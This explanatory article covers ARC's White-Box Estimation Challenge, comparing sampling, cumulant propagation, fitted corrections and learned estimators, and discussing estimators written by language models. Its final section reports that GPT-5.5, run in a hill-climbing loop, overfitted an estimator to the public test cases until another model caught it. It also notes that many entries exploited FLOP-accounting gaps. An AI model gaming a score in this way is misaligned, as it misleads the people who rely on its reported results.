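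skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling with this approach. Team Puffi measured how much of the improvement comes from the inputs alone. Independent random inputs had 2.36 times the error of the Kerdock directions, and Sobol points, a standard form of quasi-Monte Carlo, had 1.39 times. Participants' measurements don't always agree, though. Team Puffi found that adding the coordinate axes reduced the error by 19%, while another contestant, ely2sh, found a reduction of only about 1%.

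There may be little left to gain from placing the inputs better. kaileh57 published a computer-assisted proof that, in an idealised, infinitely wide version of the problem, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can have an expected error more than 0.023% below that of the full Kerdock set. If the proof is right, further progress has to come from more efficient computation, negative weights, or methods that adapt to the particular network. ednacob's leading entry probably uses at least one of these, since its error is about five times lower than those of the Kerdock entries.

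Contestants improved on plain sampling, the general method here, by using coding theory and the geometry of ReLU networks, so their samplers don't fit a simple story in which brute computation beats human knowledge. Team SOX even uses propagated means and variances to sort the neurons. A neuron whose mean is more than three standard deviations below zero is almost always off, and one whose mean is more than three above is almost always on, so it acts as a linear function. Only the neurons in between have to be treated as nonlinear.

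### Correcting the samples with formulas

Analytic methods were also useful inside the samplers as control variates. Contestants had no exact averages for neurons deep in the network, so they used estimates from a propagation formula instead.

Suppose the samples give a neuron in layer 9 an average of 0.52, while the formula gives 0.50. If the formula is right, the sampled average is too high by 0.02 by chance. Suppose also that raising the neuron by 1 raises some final output by 0.3. The correction then subtracts 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 from the sampled average of that output. But if the neuron's true average is 0.51, the correction is twice as large as it should be.

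The choice of layer is therefore a trade-off. Early layers have accurate formulas but are only weakly related to the final output. One participant found that exact controls in the first layer made the result slightly worse. Late layers are closely related to the output, but their formulas have drifted. hyojun_kwon got the best results from layer 6, where the correction reduced the error by a factor of 2.39 on networks held out for testing. A perfect formula for the second-to-last layer would have reduced it by a factor of 110.

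Another contestant, mliston, ran a similar test. With nearly exact averages, a control at layer 24 removed 45% of the error, and controls in deeper layers did better, but with the averages the formula produced, deeper controls did worse.

Controls also help less when the inputs are already evenly spread. On the full Kerdock set, a control that is a polynomial of the inputs with degree 5 or less gives a correction of exactly zero, because the set already averages such polynomials correctly. Team Puffi's correction at layer 9, which also relied on some fitted coefficients, reduced the error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The best documented entry of Phase 1 is therefore a hybrid, though most of its accuracy came from sampling.

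### Where analytic methods and sampling cross

Wu and colleagues had found that their method beat sampling at two and four layers, but in Phase 1 sampling did better at 32. It was unclear how much of this reversal came from depth and how much from width. To measure this, jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling at equal FLOPs on a grid of seven depths and five widths. Sampling got 2w runs at width w. The table shows roughly how deep a network had to be for sampling to match the analytic method.

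| Width | Depth at which sampling catches up |
|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 |
| 128 | 24 |
| 256 | 32 |
| 512 | between 32 and 48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more |

At depth 12, the analytic method was more accurate at every width. At the Phase 1 shape, the two methods were about equally accurate, with a median error ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). The comparison depends on both depth and width, and formulas keep their advantage to greater depths in wider networks.

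The analytic method compares better with sampling on the grid than it did in the contest. At width 256, sampling got only 512 runs on the grid, whereas the Phase 1 budget allowed about 65,000. The extra runs can reduce sampling's error by a factor of about 127, but a fixed formula can't use them. The formula gets the minimum multiplier of 0.1, which improves its score by a factor of 10. If the two methods were equal on the grid, sampling would therefore score about 13 times better in the contest. The point where the two methods perform equally well depends on the budget as well as the network.

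### Phase 2: cumulants in front

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says the organisers made the networks wider and shallower "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". They expect depth to remain a challenge at 16 layers. The new shape is well inside the region of jamesrahenry's grid where formulas win.

The ranking of the methods reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that uses no sampling and was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. The table traces the entry's development and includes a plain sampler and the leader for comparison. The leader's score is the product of the two figures beside it.

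| Estimator | MSE | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ARC's example, means and covariances | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2%, counted as 10% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 504aldo, with third cumulants | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 504aldo, with approximate fourth cumulants | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 504aldo, after cost reductions | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
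| marius_binner, leader on 10 September | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 16% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

ARC's simple example is about three times less accurate than sampling with the full budget, but it scores three times better because it uses so little compute. Using third cumulants increases the advantage over sampling much more, because it also gives more accurate estimates. By the last version, 504aldo's score was about 200 times better than a sampler's.

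Most of the work went into making the method fit the compute budget. Tracking third cumulants with the factorised version from the May paper would take 3.7 times that budget. Each ReLU layer adds some asymmetry to the activations, and later layers carry it forward, so by the end the estimator must track up to 15 such contributions. Leaving out even one made the error about four times larger. 504aldo first rearranged the algebra so that each contribution needs four large matrix multiplications per layer instead of about seven. Older contributions vary in fewer directions than newer ones, so the estimator stores the older ones in a shared, compressed form. This saved a fifth of the computation and increased the error by about 3%.

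The fourth cumulants took too much compute to track from layer to layer. 504aldo found that the part of them that matters is nearly proportional to the covariances, so one fitted number per layer can replace most of the calculation. This halved the error without using more compute. Nobody has explained why the relationship holds.

Methods that had won Phase 1 no longer helped. For a sampler corrected by 504aldo's formula to be worthwhile, its variance had to fall by a factor of at least 33, but the best reduction achieved was a factor of 1.5. 504aldo doesn't know how the leading entries work, but infers from their accuracy and compute use that they don't use a compressed version of the same method.

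On the public scores, ARC's expectation was wrong for Phase 1 and has been right so far for Phase 2. The Phase 2 result is weaker support because the organisers chose the network shape to help their preferred family of methods. It still shows that cumulant methods can use a large budget well when the network is wide enough, which their Phase 1 results gave little reason to expect.

### Public scores and final rankings

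None of these scores decides a prize. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner asked whether contestants could gain by fitting their entries to the public networks. The reply was that each Phase 1 submission runs on 50 public and 50 private networks, and that the private ones show whether an entry does as well on networks contestants can't see. For the Phase 2 prizes, each team designates one entry, which AIcrowd will run on new networks generated from a secret seed. If two teams' scores are too close to rank, the organisers will generate more networks.

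The new networks may be harder than the 50 on the leaderboard. The participant keenanpepper drew random sets of 50 from the 1,000 public Phase 1 networks, and only 0.19% of these sets were as easy on average as the leaderboard's. Chance also affects the error on a single network, which varied by a factor of 3 to 5 when ely2sh rotated a set of evenly spread inputs in ten different ways. Differences of a few per cent between neighbouring entries therefore mean little, but a factor of 200 between families is too large for this kind of noise to explain.

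When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still running the private evaluation for Phase 1. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026 and write-ups until 24 October, so it has no final ranking yet. A participant who asked about payment gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The organisers plan a report that will classify the submitted methods, which should show what the leaders with undocumented methods did.

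The contest will rank estimators by their average error on random networks, which rare failures hardly affect, as with the Go programs. If one input in a million raises every neuron in the last layer by 1, missing this completely adds only 10⁻¹² to an estimator's mean squared error. The participants' lowest estimate of the noise in the Phase 1 reference answers is about 60 times larger.

The contest also doesn't test estimators on networks whose weights were chosen to fool them. If the 66,048 evenly spread input directions are fixed and public, somebody could build a network that behaves normally on all of them and differently elsewhere. kaileh57's entry rotates the whole set at random before each use, so nobody can know the directions in advance. This restores the protection that random sampling gives. The rotation doesn't change the expected score on random networks, so the contest doesn't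 reward it.

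## How learned estimators did in the contest

The best-documented entries got most of their accuracy from sampling in Phase 1 and from formulas in Phase 2. Some contestants instead tried to train an estimator on examples. The contest suited this approach because labelled random networks are easy to produce and the score did not count the computation used for training.

Keenan Pepper of AE Studio made the most ambitious documented attempt at a learned estimator, in Phase 1. Pepper planned to produce a large, accurate dataset and train a scalable model on it to carry a distribution through the layers. In the forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, Pepper calls this plan "bitter-lesson-shaped". *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) reports the results of roughly 110 experiments. Pepper's co-author, Anthropic's AI model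 Claude Opus 5, wrote the text. AIcrowd graded the final entry, but the other measurements are self-reported.

### Reading the weights directly

Pepper's entry is a hybrid, but one of the experiments tested a purely learned estimator, a network that takes all the weights as input and predicts the average outputs without any propagation formulas. A Phase 1 network has about 2.1 million weights, over 400 times as many as each classifier in the 2020 zoo.

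Pepper varied the size of the weight-reading network and the number of training examples. At a fixed size, more examples reduced the error by a factor of 1.4. A larger network helped only when it also had more examples. The best version had 49 million parameters and was trained on 15,000 networks, and its mean squared error was 9.28 × 10⁻⁴.

This is a good result by the standards of earlier weight-reading networks. Guessing the same value for every neuron would give an error of roughly 0.7, so the R² is about 0.999. But sampling is a much harder baseline to beat. A single run of a contest network has a variance of about 0.04, so averaging just 44 runs would be equally accurate.

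The error was still falling as the training set grew. Pepper extrapolates the trend to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a million networks. If the error follows a power law, this implies

$$\text{MSE} \approx 9.28\times10^{-4}\left(\frac{N}{15{,}000}\right)^{-0.365},$$

where N is the number of training networks. Each doubling of the training set then reduces the error by about 22%. Pepper's hybrid has an error of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the same kind of test, 55 times lower, and the formula reaches that level at roughly a billion networks.

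Pepper estimates that the analytic formulas are worth "two to three orders of magnitude of data". The extrapolation gives almost five orders of magnitude when counted from the 15,000 networks used, and about three when counted from a million, which may be what Pepper meant. The hybrid also contains fitted parts, so its accuracy doesn't come from the formulas alone. A version of the formulas with nothing learned has an error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the weight-reading network would need about 30 million examples to match that.

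None of these numbers is reliable. If "about 2 × 10⁻⁴" means anything from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, the estimate of a billion networks could be anywhere from 150 million to 6 billion. The calculation also assumes that a trend measured on at most 15,000 networks stays the same up to about 60,000 times as many. Pepper gives the experiment only one paragraph and doesn't report whether the learned estimator had symmetry under neuron reordering built in, which could change the slope.

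### Learning to correct the formulas

The hybrid carries a description of the activations from layer to layer, as cumulant propagation does, and learns corrections to it. For each layer, it tracks every neuron's mean and third cumulant, the second moments (the average product of each pair of neurons' activations), and 32 other numbers per neuron whose meaning is set during training.

Tracking all the third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the contest budget. Pepper therefore tracks only those in which one neuron appears twice (κ_aab in the earlier notation), which fit in a 256 × 256 table. The table is a rough approximation in the deeper layers, with an R² of about 0.50 against the true values, compared with 0.93 for the full calculation.

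The learned parts work as follows.

- Two small networks add corrections to the second moments and to the table of third cumulants. Each correction has rank 16, which means that a few numbers per neuron determine the corrections for all pairs.
- Learned estimates of each neuron's skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) go into the ReLU formula.
- An attention part compares every neuron with all the others in its layer and predicts corrections to their covariances. To save computation, it corrects only one pair in eight at each layer.

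The submitted model has 392,000 parameters. Pepper trained all the parts together, adjusting the parameters to reduce the error in the final means after the whole 32-layer calculation. Training took about 3.5 GPU-hours, and many attempts failed. At the full learning rate, only one of five runs finished without producing infinite or undefined values.

Pepper generated 499,000 labelled networks but trained the model on at most 192,000 of them, using eight in each of 24,000 steps. Pepper kept the version that did best on 40 test networks, which came from step 2,999, after training on at most 24,000 networks. The remaining steps reduced the training error but not the error on the test networks.

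AIcrowd measured a mean squared error of 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ for Pepper's estimator. On 100 networks that Pepper had never used, the error was 1.63 × 10⁻⁵, which is 4.8 times lower than with all the learned parts switched off. This factor somewhat overstates the improvement, because Pepper had trained the formulas to work together with the corrections. The standard formulas had an error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 3.6 times that of the full estimator.

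The hybrid did not beat sampling. It uses as many FLOPs as 6,130 runs of the network, and quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with that many runs has an error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, 3.9 times lower than the hybrid's. A sampler that skips neurons that never switch on can do more runs with the same FLOPs, which widens the gap to 7.9 times. Pepper adds that the comparison is still tilted in the hybrid's favour, because the sampling uses Sobol points instead of the more accurate Kerdock directions.

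### An expensive part that did nothing

Pepper then switched off the submitted model's parts one at a time and measured the error on the same 100 networks.

| Part switched off | Share of the computation | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to the second moments | 2.3% | 3.53 |
| Correction to the third cumulants | 1.5% | 1.72 |
| Both of these corrections | 3.8% | 2.30 |
| Hand-derived formula for covariances | 1.3% | 1.27 |
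| Learned skewness and kurtosis | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| Attention part | 61.2% | 1.00 |

The design centred on its attention part, which took up about 90 of the experiments and held most of the learnable parameters. But switching it off changed the error by only 0.02%, because training had reduced its influence almost to zero. Without it, the hybrid would have used 5.5% of the budget instead of 13.6%, and its score would have improved from 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.50 × 10⁻⁶. Pepper found this out after Phase 1 had closed.

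The most likely explanation is that the attention part corrected too few pairs. Pepper tested this by feeding it the true third cumulants. These reduced the error by a factor of only 1.07 when the attention part handled one pair in eight, and by a factor of 3.0 when it handled every pair, but handling every pair used 26% of the computation budget. The hand-derived formula in the table also covers every pair, and when given the true third cumulants it reduced the error by the same factor of 3.0 with about 1/200 of the computation.

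So the bet failed here as Sutton's critics might expect, with a short derivation replacing a large learned component. The attention part may also have been useful on its own but redundant after the two corrections that took little compute. Pepper says that the experiment that would distinguish these explanations, retraining the model with attention as its only correction, is missing.

### Errors that cancel

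Surprisingly, switching off both corrections in the table worsens the estimates less than switching off only the correction to the second moments. This can happen when errors in different parts of an estimator cancel.

Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its average output is 0.399. An estimator that puts the mean at −0.05 and the standard deviation at 1.063 has both wrong, but still estimates the average output as 0.400. Correcting only the standard deviation lowers the estimate to 0.374, and correcting only the mean raises it to 0.424. Either correction makes the error about 40 times larger.

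Henry (2026), who competes as jamesrahenry, found the same effect in the ordinary formulas in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*. He inserted the true means or covariances at every layer and ran the rest of the calculation as usual. Pepper ran a similar test on a close variant of the submitted hybrid. The table gives the error in the last layer.

| True values inserted | Henry, formulas only | Pepper, hybrid |
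|---|---|---|
| none | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| means | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| covariances (in Pepper's case, second moments) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| both | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

(Pepper and Claude describe the true means as harmful, although by their own figures the error falls by 3%. They also give the improvement from inserting both as 22-fold, when the figures imply 26-fold.)

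Replacing estimated means with the true ones greatly improves Henry's formulas but barely helps Pepper's hybrid. This may be partly because the hybrid stores each neuron's mean and average square, then calculates the variance by subtracting the squared mean from the average square. Suppose the true mean is 1 and the true variance is 0.04. An estimator with a mean of 1.01 and an average square of 1.0601 gets the variance right, but correcting the mean to 1 without changing the average square raises the variance to 0.0601, which is 50% too high.

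Training can also create errors that cancel each other out. After Pepper added the learned correction to the second moments, replacing them with the true values raised the error from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The correction had made the second moments less accurate by adding a large false component that happened to improve the final means. A developer therefore can't check such a model by comparing its internal numbers with the truth, since its accuracy may depend on errors in those numbers. A hand-designed estimator is easier to check this way, although Henry's results show that even there a more accurate intermediate value can give a worse answer.

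The last row of the table is the most encouraging result for Pepper's approach. With the true means and second moments, the hybrid would beat quasi-Monte Carlo sampling by a factor of 4.7 at equal arithmetic, or 2.4 if the sampler skips inactive neurons. The quantities it tracks are therefore sufficient in principle, but they are hard to calculate accurately at depth 32. Pepper notes that even a perfect version would score only 1.4 to 2 times better than Pepper's sampling entry, because reducing computation below a tenth of the budget doesn't improve the contest score.

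### Fitted parts that worked

Other contestants fitted far fewer numbers and got comparable improvements. In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, pscamillo (2026) fitted just one number, the fewest of these, after noticing that propagating means and covariances overestimates the final averages by about 0.8%. Multiplying the estimates by 0.9921 reduced the mean squared error from 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the 100 public networks that Pepper later used for the tests above.

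This is about the expected amount. The average squared output is about 1, so an excess of 0.79% contributes roughly 0.0079², or 6 × 10⁻⁵, to the error.

pscamillo checked the constant for overfitting by fitting it to 80 of the networks and testing it on the other 20, in five different splits. It varied by only about 0.0001, so it isn't a result of overfitting. A regression with 15 features did no better than multiplying by the constant. The excess is absent in the first layer, builds up with depth and then levels off. Nobody has derived the constant's value, and it changes with the network's width and depth, so each new shape requires a new fit.

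On those 100 networks, pscamillo's estimator, which has one parameter, had only 1.6 times the error of Pepper's, which has 392,000. The two estimators use somewhat different formulas, so the ratio doesn't measure exactly what the extra parameters added. But it suggests that most of the error that learning could easily remove was a simple bias.

Henry fitted 512 coefficients, 16 for each layer, to 40 networks. The order of fitting matters because errors cancel. Henry first tried to correct each layer separately, using formulas that are nearly exact when given the true inputs. These formulas reduced the bias of a single layer's means from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but raised the error of the full calculation from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

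Henry therefore fitted the first layer's coefficients, ran the training networks through the corrected first layer, fitted the second layer to the results, and so on. Each layer's coefficients then account for the errors the estimator makes in earlier layers. Robotics researchers use the same idea, called DAgger, to train a program on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

This reduced the error on held-out networks to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, 8.4 times lower than that of ARC's two-cumulant method. On 56 networks that Henry hadn't used at any stage of the design, the error was 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, and AIcrowd graded the entry at 5.9 × 10⁻⁶.

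The entry still uses some sampling, though. It runs each network on 4,096 random inputs to measure the higher cumulants that the corrections need. Averaging the outputs of those runs would give an error of about 1 × 10⁻⁵, and the formulas and fitted coefficients together reduce that error by less than a factor of two. With the same number of FLOPs as the whole entry, plain sampling could run each network about 8,800 times, for an error of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. Henry says that sampling is more accurate and that Henry's own sampling entry scored better.

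hyojun_kwon's *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) describes a similar correction from the eight-layer warm-up round. A linear regression at each layer predicts the error in the means from quantities the formulas have already calculated, and the corrected means go on to the next layer. It reduced the error on held-out networks from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The write-up credits this learned step with most of the gain.

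Team Puffi's cumulant entry fitted a different part, the rule that rebuilds each layer's fourth cumulants from a few patterns in the covariances. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the team fitted the rule's coefficients to 160 networks and tested them on 30 new ones. The error was 77% lower than with ARC's third-cumulant method and 48% lower than with its fourth-cumulant method, which needs about 200 times as much computation. It was still nearly eight times higher than with evenly spread sampling on the same networks.

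In all of these cases, people chose the form of the correction and fitted its numerical values to data. This is a modest success for learning, and a few dozen to a few hundred networks were enough training data.

### Fitted parts that failed

More flexible corrections mostly failed on new networks. pscamillo trained gradient-boosted trees, the method that had worked best in the 2020 zoo, to predict the error left after the scaling. On held-out networks, they made the final estimate slightly worse. Trees trained on shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn, did equally well on the test networks. The original trees had memorised some of the training data but found no pattern that carried over.

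Depth seems to be the reason. In the second layer, the same kind of model could predict most of the error, with an R² of 0.94, but the R² fell by a factor of about 2.7 every five layers and was indistinguishable from zero by the last layers. A correction applied only at the end therefore comes after the error has stopped being predictable for this kind of model, which fits the success of Henry's and hyojun_kwon's corrections at every layer.

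*A technique census of Phase 1* lists further failures of this kind. One contestant's small nonlinear corrections made the error 3.5 times worse on data not used to develop them. Another contestant's learned correction reduced the bias by a factor of 2.3, but it needed to reduce it by a factor of about 17. Henry, who compiled the census, concludes that corrections work when contestants fit them to the estimator's own run through the layers, and fail when contestants add them afterwards as local patches.

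Even a learned model that takes part in the whole calculation can reduce the overall error while increasing the part that matters. hyojun_kwon tested a learned propagator in place of the formulas that supply the control variate's averages. Its overall error in those averages was 23% smaller, but its error was 11% larger in the only directions that affect the control variate, so the submitted entry kept the formulas. To see how both can happen, suppose the error is 3 in a direction that matters and 4 in one that doesn't, for a total length of 5. If those errors change to 3.33 and 1.93, the total length falls by 23% to 3.85, but the error in the direction that matters grows by 11%.

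Pepper ran into the same problem with the table of third cumulants. Learned corrections raised its R² in the deeper layers from 0.48 to about 0.74, but after retraining, the hybrid's error was still 1.98 × 10⁻⁵. When Pepper mixed in some of the true values instead, the table's R² was slightly lower, at 0.71, but the error fell to 1.56 × 10⁻⁵. Adding random noise to the true values, no larger than the table's usual errors, raised the hybrid's error from 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, and further training couldn't undo the increase. Training can apparently adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones.

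Henry found the opposite weakness in the chain of fitted corrections, which tolerates noise much better than bias. A filter that reduced the noise in the sampled cumulants lowered the variance of the final estimate by 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ but added 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ of squared bias. Both results show that one can't tell whether a learned part helps from its own accuracy, and has to test the complete estimator on new networks.

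### Would more training have helped?

These results can be read as a loss for learned estimators. The pure weight-reading network was only as accurate as sampling with 44 runs. The largest hybrid did worse than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic, and its most general component contributed nothing. The fitted parts that helped were small and relied on formulas that people had derived.

A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that nobody tried very hard to train a learned estimator. Pepper's training took a few GPU-hours, and 15,000 examples are very few for a network with 49 million parameters. Random networks are easy to generate, so the training set could grow almost without limit.

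Pepper labelled each training network with about two million runs, or 9 × 10¹² FLOPs. Labelling a billion networks this way would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need nearly three years, and a thousand of them would need about a day. Less precise labels would probably be enough and would take less compute. Training on the billion networks would add to the total, but a large AI company could afford it.

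However, a billion examples would only bring the weight-reading network level with the hybrid, which still loses to sampling. By the same formula, matching the grader's plain sampler's error of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ would take more than 6 trillion networks. Extrapolating that far is too uncertain for a forecast, but it suggests that more data alone wouldn't have won the contest. The learned estimator would need a design whose error falls faster as the training set grows.

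The smaller models don't seem to have needed more training either. Pepper's hybrid stopped improving on test networks after an eighth of its training run. Henry found that quadratic corrections overfitted with 40 training networks and did no better than linear ones with 96. These models had probably learned most of what their form could express, so Sutton's advice would be to make them more flexible and give them more data at the same time. The pure weight-reading network had that flexibility, and it was still improving in Pepper's tests.

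The limit on computation is another reason for caution. Training didn't count toward the limit, but running the finished estimator did. If a network with 49 million parameters processed each of the 8,192 neurons separately, it would take about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, three times the limit. The limit is fair to all the methods, since the purpose is to beat sampling at equal computation. But the contest therefore tested only small learned estimators, and only on random networks, where hand-derived mathematics is strongest. How good a very large learned estimator could be remains untested there.

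Phase 2 has so far added little evidence about learned estimators beyond 504aldo's one fitted number per layer. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry with no trained parts. It averages two estimates, with 75% of the weight on one from propagated covariances and 25% on one from sampling. The sampling estimate has 2.7 times the error of the covariance estimate, but the two sets of errors are almost unrelated, so the average has 25% less error than the covariance estimate alone. Choosing the best weight for each network using the right answers would reduce the error by only another 1.7%, so training a model to choose the weight would help very little.

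The Phase 2 networks have eight times as many weights as the Phase 1 networks, and each labelling run takes eight times as much computation. Both changes make it harder to learn from weights alone. But Phase 2 is still open, so someone may yet enter a larger learned estimator.

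## Estimators written by language models

The contestants who trained an estimator wanted a fitted model to replace formulas that people had derived. Sutton's pattern could also hold for the design of the estimator. A language model could write an estimator as ordinary code, measure its score, revise the code and repeat this thousands of times. The result would still be an explicit algorithm, but one that people hadn't designed. In Sutton's terms, the language model supplies the learning and the repeated attempts supply the search, and both can use more computation as it gets cheaper.

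Language models have already improved on hand-designed algorithms elsewhere. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, which multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, needs 7 × 7 = 49 when applied twice to the 4 × 4 case. The reduction compounds when a program repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. Multiplying 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five rounds of splitting, so the count falls from 49⁵, about 282 million, to 48⁵, about 255 million.

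Anyone can check whether that procedure is correct by multiplying out the formulas. An estimator's score is less conclusive, because it depends on which networks the estimator was tested on and how the grader counts computation.

### ARC's experiment with language models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up its contest partly to find out what language models could do, and it encouraged contestants to use them as much as they liked. It now seemed possible to make progress on some of ARC's core problems by hill-climbing, which means making changes and keeping those that improve a well-defined score. Language models were also rapidly getting better at such problems. But ARC wasn't sure that strong entries written mainly by models would provide insights that apply beyond the contest.

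The prizes reflect this doubt. Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 go to the method that most improves understanding of the problem. Contestants may use language models here too, but they must disclose how much the models wrote and label any explanation they haven't checked. ARC is less interested in fine-tuned constants and opaque, model-optimised code, but it will consider model-written code if people can understand it.

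### What contestants say the models did

The evidence comes from contestants' unverified accounts. After the warm-up round, the organisers thought contestants had used language models for many of the best entries, but didn't know how much.

One Phase 1 contestant credits language models with almost all the research, ideas and experiments. The contestant first told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to rewrite ARC's published third-cumulant algorithm and improve it in a loop. Later, Anthropic's Fable generated ideas and directed a group of GPT agents. The resulting sampler scored about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ in the contestant's tests, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the grader's plain sampler.

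The same contestant published a list of 69 rejected ideas, each with the measurement that ruled it out. One of them, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, reduced a sampler's variance to 56% of its previous value but added about 2,000 times as much squared bias as that reduction could offset. People competing for a high score have little reason to document so many failures, so doing this may be the way cheap model labour helps other researchers most.

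Another contestant, andrei_bulzan, described in *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801* an entry that scored 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, nearly six times better than plain sampling. According to the census, andrei_bulzan reported using "billions of tokens" without touching a line of code in an editor during the competition. A third contestant, bgrubbs1984, wrote that Codex and Claude, two AI coding tools, "did the bulk of the work". bgrubbs1984 reported that the biggest advance came after a week of little progress with Claude, when Codex pursued a stated goal on its own and the entry rose by 10 to 15 places.

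None of these accounts shows how well the same people would have done without language models. The first contestant also gave GPT-5.5 a starting algorithm that researchers had already published. andrei_bulzan warns that the loops get stuck on solutions that small changes can't improve, which suggests that a person still has to decide when to change direction.

There is also a question of how independent the entries were. Four teams built the same complete set of 66,048 evenly spread input directions. andrei_bulzan suspects that language models may have led contestants to similar designs, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence than four separate discoveries would be. But the teams may also have converged because the design is good, as kaileh57's proof about the idealised problem suggests. One contestant, zacharymartinot, wrote up the problem without a language model and reached several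 of the same conclusions as the others. (The statement covers only the writing, so it doesn't rule out that models helped with the research.)

### What people can do with explicit code

An estimator written by a language model is code, so people can examine it in ways that are difficult with a trained network that reads weights. According to the census, all 14 write-ups in its main update disclosed help from language models, and several show the advantages of being able to examine the code.

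One advantage of estimators written by language models is that people can read the code and find mistakes. ely2sh checked an entry's input directions and found that one of the 129 sets of axes was missing. In ely2sh's tests, the missing set made little difference, and a theorem ely2sh then proved helps to explain why. For a given number of sets, the expected error in an infinitely wide ReLU network is lowest when any two directions from different sets are equally close to a right angle. The other 128 sets had this property.

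People can also remove parts of an estimator to measure what each contributes. andrei_bulzan measured a mean squared error of 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ with independent random inputs, 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ after pairing each input with its opposite, and 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ after also making the inputs perpendicular. The complete entry, which adds the Kerdock directions and corrections from propagated moments, reached 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. The last step changed several things at once, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the directions and how much from the corrections.

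A part that works in one entry can be reused in another. pranay212 combined Team SOX's method of sorting neurons with a different set of evenly spread inputs and got a lower mean squared error than Team SOX had. By contrast, a layer moved from one weight-reading network to another would usually need retraining.

Finally, one can sometimes prove things about explicit code. kaileh57 derived a proof after submitting the entry and published the commands for checking it. The proof uses arithmetic that tracks rounding errors, but it doesn't cover the step in which the submitted program skips inactive neurons.

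Some such tests can also be run on trained models. Pepper switched off the parts of a trained hybrid one at a time and found that the largest did nothing. But this shows only whether a part matters, not what rule it applies.

Explicit code can still be hard to understand. In the discussion of andrei_bulzan's report, an organiser wrote that language models had clearly written most of the text in many Phase 1 write-ups, and that a few more hours of human work would have made the vast majority easier to review. Another contestant, who had struggled with reports of 20 to 50 pages, suggested a ten-page limit.

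Nor is the analysis always right. The contestant with 69 rejected ideas found an error in the code that had judged some of them. The code ran an estimator three times with independent samples and compared the error of a single run, M₁, with the error of the average of the three, M₃. If b² is the squared bias and σ² is the variance of one run, then

$$M_1 = b^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad M_3 = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b^2 = \frac{3M_3 - M_1}{2}.$$

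The code had used M₃ itself as the squared bias. For an unbiased estimator with a variance of 3, M₃ is 1, so the code would report a squared bias of 1 instead of 0. The mistake reversed at least one verdict. The contestant could correct it because the raw measurements were still available, but a reader who trusted the summary would have dismissed an idea for the wrong reason.

### Searching for a better score

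A search keeps whatever improves the score, even if the improvement comes from a flaw in the test. When the Alignment Research Center announced the contest, it warned that the program that counts FLOPs was "definitely hackable" and made contestants responsible for their entries, whether or not a language model had written them.

The contestant who used GPT-5.5 in a loop had a related problem during the warm-up round. The score suddenly improved, so the contestant asked a different language model to check the work. It found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. The contestant then banned this and added regular checks. In Phase 1, marius_binner pointed out that another team's entry used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, which is very unlikely by chance.

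Such problems were common enough that the organisers had to change the grader during Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) reports that many submissions exploited gaps in the accounting to get artificially low FLOP counts, and that some were clearly overfitted to the public networks. It doesn't distinguish gaps found by language models from those found by people. AIcrowd changed how many FLOPs the operations counted for and regraded the affected entries. Contestants complained in *Request to extend the deadline of Phase 1* that they no longer knew their real scores, and the organisers gave them more time.

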